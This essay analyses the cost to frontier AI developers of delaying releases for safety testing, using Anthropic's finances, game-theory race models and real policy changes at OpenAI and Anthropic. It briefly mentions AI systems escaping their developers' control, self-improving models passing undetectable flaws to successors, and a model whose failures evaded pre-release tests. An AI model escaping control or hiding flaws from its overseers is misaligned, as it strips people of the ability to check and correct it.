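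The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to about $11.5 billion, but in the third quarter it rose by a little under half. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's for practical work during this period and expects growth to recover with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Other explanations are possible, including lower demand in summer. Anthropic still added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue, so if its models were weaker, falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed its growth without causing customers to leave in large numbers.

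### Contracts that the developer must pay anyway

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In theory, this secures a scarce resource for the company that signs first, which need not be the one that releases first. So a developer that delays a model by three months keeps its place in the queue for chips.

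It also still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's purchases and leases total about $895 billion, and several estimates are narrower. The cloud contracts alone come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which can't be canceled, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, about 80 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay regardless of use. Another estimate, of up to $807 billion, includes agreements that are still conditional, for instance on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

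One of the contracts, with SpaceX's AI company, will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would owe $9.3 billion over three months whether it released on time or delayed, so the payment is not a cost of waiting and does not belong in *W*.

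The contracts raise *W* by increasing how much a company loses when it loses a sale. Tom's Hardware estimates that from each dollar of sales, Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving customers and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners, which leaves 66 cents. A company that rents chips only when it needs them loses that 66 cents with each dollar of lost sales, but a company that has already paid for the chips loses 81 cents if they stand idle, because it can't save the 15 cents.

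At present, the spare chips would probably not stand idle. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use the chips to serve other customers or train the next model. That will become harder as new capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Revenue would have to grow by half from the third quarter's rate to equal that sum. Anthropic has enough cash to get through a delay of some months, but several years without growth would be a serious problem.

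### Investors who have paid for growth

Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Register, as quoted by Tsai. Investors who value such a company at well over $1 trillion are paying almost entirely for profits they expect later, so they watch for any sign of slower growth. Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue came out, before the shares were on sale, thezvi reports.

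*W* already includes most of the lost profit that makes the share price fall. The fall becomes a separate cost if the company has to sell new shares at the lower price, or if employees paid partly in shares leave. The founders have enough votes to stop disappointed shareholders from dismissing them, but engineers can still leave.

### The belief that a lead will compound

Leads in AI have been short so far, but many people at frontier developers expect them to grow as AI does more of the research. The company with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner, then use that one to build the next. If AI systems eventually design their successors without human help, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement.

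According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, this is Anthropic's core business plan. The company calls it "closing the loop" and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that a self-improving model could pass its flaws to its successors, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

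The evidence that AI already speeds up research is mostly about code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. It also said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Mint reported that by the third quarter the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But thezvi thought Anthropic's models were behind that quarter. Anthropic was not pulling away, either because the extra code did little to improve its models or because OpenAI had sped up just as much.

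Faster research can still make a short lead more valuable. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another on the same path, and the ability of their models doubles every year. The leader's model is then 19 percent better. If ability doubles every three months instead, the leader's model is twice as good, and if it doubles every month, eight times as good. The follower still reaches each level three months after the leader, but its product looks much worse on any given day.

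The lead itself would grow from three months to six only if the follower passed through the same stages more slowly than the leader did. That could happen if the leader had bought most of the chips or kept its best methods secret. Copying tends to shorten the lead, because the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. A shortage of chips may also slow both companies, since AI-written code is of limited use until they have the computing time to test it.

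The compounding argument also depends on what the developer delays. A model helps its developer's research when the developer's own staff use it, whether or not customers can. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. If Anthropic tested a finished model for three extra months before selling it, and its researchers used the model in the meantime, it would lose sales but keep most of the research advantage. Pausing training or internal use would set it back far more. The dangers of self-improvement arise mainly inside the company, so the precautions against them are the ones most likely to make it lose its lead.

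### The cost of a three-month delay

A new model brings in extra sales, and a delay affects them in different ways. A bank that wants to rewrite its old software will buy the same amount of work in April as it would have bought in January, so the developer only receives the money later. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers in January will never buy those answers in April. Some existing customers may also move to a rival with a better model. The cost is approximately

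*W* = *m* × [(1 − *u*) × *g* + *x* × *v* × *y*]

where *m* is the profit kept from each dollar of sales and *g* is the extra sales the new model would have made during the delay. The share of those sales that customers merely postpone is *u*. The rest of the formula covers existing customers: *v* is the developer's current sales per quarter, *x* the share that moves to rivals, and *y* the number of quarters it stays away. The formula ignores interest on postponed sales, which is small.

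Take a developer of Anthropic's size, with sales of $17 billion a quarter and a profit of 66 cents on the dollar, and suppose that a new model would add $4 billion in its first quarter. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the cost of a three-month delay could be:

| What customers do | Lost profit |
|---|---|
| Postpone all the extra purchases | $60 million |
| Postpone half and never make the rest | $1.3 billion |
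| The same, and 5 percent of existing sales go to rivals for six months | $2.4 billion |
| The same, but those sales stay away for two years | $5.8 billion |

The highest estimate is almost a hundred times the lowest for a delay of the same length. Suppose the delay allows tests that cut the chance of a serious incident by three percentage points. If customers postpone all their purchases, the tests pay for themselves if an incident would cost the company at least $2 billion. In the last case, an incident would have to cost more than $190 billion.

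If customers can switch suppliers easily, more of them will leave during a delay, but they will also come back sooner, so the delay won't necessarily cost the developer more. Losing 20 percent of sales for six months costs as much as losing 5 percent for two years.

A developer can estimate *x* and *y* from its own records by tracking what customers spend in the months after a rival releases a better model, but outsiders have to guess. The table may understate the loss, because the customers who left might have increased their spending severalfold if they had stayed. It may overstate the loss while chips are scarce, because other customers would replace those who leave.

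The table also assumes that the next model arrives on time. If the delay also pushed every later model back by three months, the company would receive all its expected growth a quarter late. At the same interest rate, that would cost about 2.4 percent of its value, or $40 billion for a company worth $1.7 trillion. The company can avoid much of this loss if it starts training the next model while it tests the current one.

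Someone who believes that a lead compounds would add another term, the reduction in the company's chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. If a delay reduced that chance by one percentage point and winning were worth $2 trillion, this term would be $20 billion, more than three times the largest figure in the table. Nobody has good evidence for either number, and an executive could justify skipping almost any test by guessing slightly higher.

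## Adding up the calculation when rivals may not wait

The profit a developer loses by waiting, *W*, depends mostly on whether its rivals wait too. Economists would call the release decision a game, because each company's profit depends on what the others choose.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A developer worth $100 billion has finished a model and is considering waiting three months to run more tests. The tests would cost $100 million. The delay would cost another $1 billion in profit, of which $900 million would go to rivals that release in the meantime. Nobody would earn the remaining $100 million, because some customers would buy less.

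The tests would cut the chance of a serious incident costing the company $3 billion by one percentage point, an expected saving of $30 million. They would also cut the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm by 0.2 percentage points. That is worth $2 billion to society but only $200 million to the company, which can't lose more than its total value of $100 billion.

If the company waits alone, it loses $1.1 billion for a benefit of $230 million, so it releases without waiting. If all its rivals wait too, it keeps the $900 million, so waiting costs only $200 million and leaves it $30 million better off. If the company had to bear the whole harm of a disaster, the tests would be worth $2.03 billion to it, and it would wait even if nobody else did.

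The $900 million is a loss to the company but not to society, because it only moves from one company to another. Society pays $200 million, plus whatever customers lose by getting the model later, and avoids $2 billion of expected harm. But this assumes rivals don't cause the same disaster. If a terrorist could use a rival's untested model instead, society would gain much less from one company's delay.

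### How easily the result changes

A margin of $30 million is very small for a company of this size. The table changes one input at a time and, except in the last row, assumes that all rivals wait.

| Change | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Gain from waiting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 200 | 30 |
| Tests cut the disaster risk by 0.3 points | 330 | 200 | 130 |
| Tests cut the disaster risk by 0.1 points | 130 | 200 | −70 |
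| Tests don't prevent serious incidents | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Company is worth $80 billion | 190 | 200 | −10 |
| Tests cost $150 million | 230 | 250 | −20 |
| Customers buy $200 million less, not $100 million | 230 | 300 | −70 |
| A rival that takes a tenth of the $900 million won't wait | 230 | 290 | −60 |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so two honest executives with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions. The last row is the most discouraging for anyone hoping for an agreement. If companies that refuse to wait take just $30 million, a thirtieth of the profit at stake, everyone else gains nothing by waiting.

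The other two results are less sensitive to the assumed risk reduction. Waiting alone would pay only if the tests cut the disaster risk by at least 1.07 points, more than five times the assumed figure. If the company bore the whole harm, a cut of 0.11 points would be enough.

### Two companies, four outcomes

The $30 million gain is the difference between everyone waiting and nobody waiting. But a company whose rivals have agreed to wait could release alone and take their customers, so it doesn't follow that the company should wait too.

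Askell and colleagues set out this problem in a table. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it invests less. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. Each pair of payoffs lists company 1's first.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 cooperates | *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> | *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> |
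| Company 1 defects | *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> | *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> |

If *p* is the probability that company 2 will cooperate, as company 1 sees it, company 1 should cooperate when

*p* × *a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *b*<sub>1</sub> > *p* × *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *d*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose that two companies like the one in the example face each other, and count the outcome where both release as zero. If both wait, each gains $30 million (*a*). If only one waits, it loses $870 million (*b*), and the one that releases gains the $900 million its rival gave up (*c*). With these numbers the condition fails for every value of *p*, because company 1 is $870 million worse off by waiting, whatever it expects company 2 to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies would prefer both waiting to both releasing, but each has a reason to release.

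Askell and colleagues use a slightly broader definition of a collective action problem, which also covers companies that defect only because they expect others to. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | *a* = $30 million |
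| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | *b* = −$870 million |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a rival's cooperation pays less | *c* = $900 million |
| Shared downside | Defecting together is worse | *d* = 0 |

Trust is useless in the example as it stands, but changing the other factors can make it matter. Suppose the two companies sign a binding contract that requires either one to pay a $1 billion penalty if it releases while the other waits. A company that releases alone would then lose $100 million, and company 1 should wait if it is more than 87 percent sure that company 2 will. If the penalty goes to the company that waited, that company ends up $130 million ahead instead of $870 million behind, so waiting is the better choice even without any trust.

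Liability reduces both *c* and *d*, because a company that skimps on safety has to expect to pay damages whether or not its rival skimps too. Companies can also misjudge these numbers. Askell and colleagues warn that if one company thinks the risks are small, a more careful competitor has reason to fear that the first company will not wait, and may then not wait either.

### A race with one winner

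The table allows only two choices, but real companies can cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how far companies would cut it in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

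Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

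Armstrong and colleagues worked out similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If *μ* is 2, so that the most capable team possible has an edge over the least capable that is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, the chances of a disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
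|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. With private information, however, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. If *μ* is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of a disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

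Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make teams less safe. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so its safety level is the gap between it and the runner-up divided by the enmity. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions. In this model, having no information about capabilities is always at least as safe as having some. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when both *μ* and *e* are low.

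Frontier developers publish test scores with most releases and rarely lead for long, so they look like well-informed teams with small gaps between them. But the model also assumes that the tiniest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), relaxes this assumption by letting luck affect who wins. Cutting corners on safety then raises a company's chance of winning by less, so companies generally do less of it. Shared information also often makes the race safer, because companies that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

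### Racing when the prize has a negative value

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is the worst possible outcome for anyone, so entering the race always has some appeal. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether companies might race even if they expected to be worse off winning than if nobody built the technology.

The prize in their model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the three economists call doom. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

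In the model, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, competition raises the risk so much that the expected value is negative, but the companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She was quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work.

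Suppose, using invented figures, that winning the race to AGI safely is worth $100 billion, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each company $300 billion, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, the winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −$20 billion, and the loser can expect −$90 billion. Both would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would leave each at zero, but a company that is sure somebody will build it would still rather win. Winning has a negative expected value once competition pushes the risk above 25 percent.

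In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it also makes AGI safer, because a company with something to gain spends part of the extra resources protecting that gain. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk. Restricting chips could therefore reduce the risk in a market with many companies but increase it in a market with few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't say what the critical number is for the real AI industry, and it would depend on values nobody has measured.

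They also found that a company can sometimes help itself by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. Such a promise would achieve nothing in the earlier two-company example, where the rival gains $870 million by releasing either way. It works better when rivals can choose how much to slow down. In the model, AI executives also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone lets each company be careful without falling behind.

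Tan (2025) reached an even bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model of two developers racing for AGI, a catastrophe would hurt both equally, so each expects the same harm from it whether it releases first or waits, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. A larger one only widens what he calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which companies release even though they expect to lose by it.

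The two-company example shows part of this effect. Suppose the $1 trillion disaster would also destroy the other company. Each company's tests would then give the other protection worth $200 million, so if both waited, each would gain $230 million instead of $30 million. But company 1 gets this protection whether or not it runs its own tests, so it would still gain $870 million more by releasing alone than by waiting.

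Tan suggests two remedies, which are to make a developer liable for the harm to both players and to share the prize so that a developer loses less by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) added prize-sharing to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that it could leave both the companies and society better off. Tan accepts that no court could collect damages after human extinction, but he thinks the threat of liability would still deter companies beforehand. That seems too hopeful even for smaller disasters if the company lacks the assets to pay damages.

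### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Mattias Polborn, one of the economists behind the model with the critical number, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about competitors a year earlier. He argued in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) that two companies are the worst case and that each further competitor makes the others less reckless.

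Each company in that model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, *x*. A looser technology is more powerful, but if anyone's *x* exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe that costs them 1. Otherwise the companies compete for a prize worth *π*, and company *i* wins with probability

*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*α*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*α*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>*N*</sub><sup>*α*</sup>)

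where *α* measures how much a small advantage matters. With two companies and an *α* of 3, a company whose *x* is 10 percent higher than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time. If *α* is 30, it wins 95 percent of the time.

In Polborn's model, a company that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses market share without making anyone safer, so it has a reason to take less care until it matches that rival. All the companies end up equally reckless, at the level set by the one that most wants to win.

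Polborn worked through a case where the risk rises in proportion to *x* and winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. His formula gives the following chances of a catastrophe, provided the companies settle on the safest outcome that none of them has a reason to leave:

| Companies | *α* = 3 | *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Complete recklessness is always another possible outcome, because a company gains nothing by keeping its restraint if everyone else has dropped all of theirs. If *α* is high enough, recklessness is the only possible outcome.

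The two models give different results for competitors because they rest on different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions count. With more rivals, a company is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting, and it cuts more corners. Polborn assumes that the least careful company puts everyone at risk even if it loses. A company that loosens its restrictions more than anyone else therefore adds the full risk however many rivals it has, but with more rivals the extra *x* is less likely to make it the winner.

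In the draft by Emery and colleagues, the risk depends on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Giving the loser's precautions more weight generally makes the race more dangerous, because each company relies on the other to be careful. Companies in Polborn's model can't do that, since another company's caution can't make up for their own recklessness.

Each assumption fits some AI risks better than others. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen would try the model with the weakest safeguards, whichever company was in the lead, so Polborn's version seems to fit misuse better. If the danger is a self-improving system that escapes its developer's control, the first company to build one matters most, so the version in *Racing to the Precipice* seems to fit better.

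Polborn's reassuring result also requires that winning is worth no more to a company than what it would lose in a catastrophe. That is a mild assumption for people who expect to die in the catastrophe, but much less so for a company that cares only about profit. A developer that can lose at most $100 billion and hopes to win $2 trillion has a *π* of 20. With an *α* of 3, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 58 percent for two companies and 63 percent for three, so in this case an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous.

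### Agreements, repeated decisions and waiting for someone else

*AI races*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, mainly argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because they would all have better options. They could, for instance, draw lots to decide who drops out, or agree to enforce one part of safety, such as publishing their safety research.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams drop all their precautions when capability hardly matters (*μ* is close to zero), and a disaster is almost certain. Even bitter rivals should prefer to toss a coin and have the loser drop out, because each team would have an even chance of winning and the winner could build its AI in complete safety.

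But once the coin has landed, the loser would have a reason to carry on in secret, and the winner, knowing this, would have a reason to hurry. Ord's argument is therefore strongest where companies can enforce a bargain, for example by merging. It gives good reason to doubt that companies would knowingly accept near-certain disaster, but weaker reason to expect them to avoid a 2 percent risk. When the risk is smaller, companies gain less from an agreement, so a smaller temptation is enough to break it.

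In most race models, companies also decide only once. Frontier developers release several AI models a year, so a company that breaks an agreement today has to deal with the same rivals next time. Askell and colleagues think this makes cooperation easier, and that single-decision race models probably overstate the problem.

Suppose the two companies in the example face the same choice every six months, and each will permanently stop waiting if the other releases early. Releasing early gains a company $870 million now but costs it $30 million in every later round. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, those later losses are worth about $615 million today, so the company still releases early. If the disaster would destroy both companies, releasing early costs $230 million in every later round, worth about $4.7 billion today, so the company keeps the agreement to wait. The harm from a rival's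 disaster had no effect when the companies chose only once, but it gives them a strong reason to preserve an agreement they expect to last.

The result reverses again if the race might end soon. If there is a one in four chance after each round that someone wins permanently, future cooperation is worth only about $580 million, so cheating is more profitable.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem in a race with many rounds and a large final prize. In each round, a company can pay for precautions or skip them and move faster. If skipping them makes a company 50 percent faster, the problem arises when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range, the companies would do better collectively by being safe, but they copy the most successful companies and become unsafe.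 Below 33 percent, they are better off taking the risk, although this counts only their own payoffs and not the harm to outsiders.

Han and colleagues also modelled companies that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. This strategy works well in many repeated games but made no difference here, because a company that ignored safety throughout could win the prize before retaliation hurt it much. Sanctions that slowed reckless companies could help, but in the model they sometimes suppressed fast development that would have been worth the risk.

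Competition can even make companies wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two companies that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it privately first. A release reveals whether the model is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the two models are similar, each company also learns about its own model from its rival's release. If private tests are not very informative, both may hold back, hoping the other will go first and find the problems.

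The same model produces a race to the bottom when tests are better and the first company to release gains a large advantage. The race becomes more likely as the companies' AI models become more alike, because a company whose own model is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain by taking customers early. In some cases each company would wait if it expected the other to, but both release because each fears the other will release first. A believable promise to wait can solve that problem, but not the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier example, where each company prefers to release even if it is certain that the other will wait.

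### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about whether the race has an end. Tan assumes that the first company to build AGI wins practically everything and the second almost nothing, so there is no later round in which to punish cheating. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides hold back if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they could gain by moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in that model decide before the race starts, while his are already racing and assume that their rival is speeding up.

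Leads have been short so far, which makes the market look more like a series of rounds than a single race. But developers who believe that a small lead will soon compound have a reason to treat the next model as the last round. Cooperation that would hold if companies expected ten more rounds can therefore break down if they expect only one, even when the release schedule is the same.

Several of these models also treat the rival's determination as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It adds that supporters of racing probably overestimate the prize, so racing may not be in anyone's own interest. In the payoff table, a company that speeds up lowers *p* for everyone else. This objection is persuasive when rivals are undecided, but much less so when they would gain by releasing early whatever the company did.

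Nearly all the models assume that safety slows a company down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is often hard to separate from making a better product, and that fierce competition will produce considerable investment against many kinds of accident. A test that stops a chatbot from deleting a customer's files may bring in more sales than it delays. The assumption holds much better for rare catastrophes, where the paper finds that companies neglect research and rush tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers would pay little for protection against such catastrophes, so those are the precautions a company is most likely to drop when its rivals don't wait.

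## What developers did when safety cost them time or money

If competition makes companies drop precautions that customers won't pay for, it should be visible in their decisions. Since April 2025, frontier developers have publicly loosened some safety commitments and accepted delays to keep others. They seldom publish how much time or money they lost by a decision, so most of these losses have to be estimated, and the reasons they give may not be their only ones.

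### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some testers of o3, a later reasoning model, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

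OpenAI replied that its tests had become more efficient, partly through automation. Days later, it gave a similar explanation in its revised safety framework, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). It said it was releasing better models "more often than ever", so it needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI was relying on automated tests to speed up product development.

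Developers have an obvious incentive to shorten testing because they lose profit by waiting. A company that releases a model every two months can't test each one for six months unless it accepts selling a model that is three releases old. Automated tests may work as well as people at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of, but they are less likely to find new ones. In 2026, OpenAI found that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the pre-release tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Internal use is in effect a longer test, so the episode supports the case for more testing time.

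### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Under the revised framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability, for example one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, without adequate safeguards. For "Critical" capability, which could create an entirely new kind of danger, it also requires safeguards during development. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

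OpenAI attached conditions to this. It must confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that a terrorist will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a developer that keeps much stronger ones loses customers without protecting anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

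How much the clause permits depends on whether the two companies' safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's stop 99 percent. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 41 percent of the time. If OpenAI then loosened its safeguards to stop only 61 percent, he would succeed 63 percent of the time, so the condition about overall risk would forbid the change. But if everything that gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the rival's, his chance would be 40 percent before and after the change, and OpenAI could make it. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI itself would judge how large it is.

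The clause might even deter rivals a little, because a developer gains less from dropping its safeguards if it expects OpenAI to do the same. But such threats failed in the race that Han and colleagues modelled.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. In 2026 it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

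Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes a commitment to pause development.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and justifies this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could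 no longer do its safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is fairly strong if the danger comes from the least careful company, because Anthropic's pause would do nothing to stop it. It is weaker if Anthropic's own model might escape control or help an attacker in a way that other models can't. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before rivals had put it in the situation it feared, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

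Anthropic has committed to keeping the precautions it was already paying for, including its filters against biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do. Protection against the best-equipped attackers, such as hostile governments, would cost far more. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security to the industry for AI that could greatly speed up research, while its own promise is to pursue ambitious research projects on security. The decision rule would predict this division, but a sincere company might also promise only what it was confident it could deliver.

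Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

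Anthropic has promised to wait when it has a lead and when its close rivals are all careful. It would lose relatively little by waiting in either situation. It has made no such promise for when even one close rival is careless, which is when waiting would set it back more. Leads at the frontier have typically lasted about seven weeks, so the promise to wait while ahead might not delay it for long.

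The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The blogger thinks the Wall Street Journal oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but was not wrong. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have said so from the start.

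In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports. That makes a risky decision easier to see but doesn't require anyone to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

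### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic kept a different principle at considerable risk to its business. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors.

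The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, because other customers might leave too. Its sales were running at about $14 billion a year that February. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order.

A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in late March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic had reason to make the threatened loss sound large, since it was asking the court for protection. Its revenue still grew quickly that year.

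Refusing also brought some commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within a day or so of the order, and giving way would probably have upset employees who had joined Anthropic for its principles. But the company could hardly have counted on new app users to replace billions of dollars from businesses, so this decision is the hardest one here to explain by profit.

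Losing the government as a customer doesn't slow Anthropic's research, whereas pausing training would. A company that believed a technical lead would compound could therefore sensibly give up the contract and still refuse to promise a pause.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

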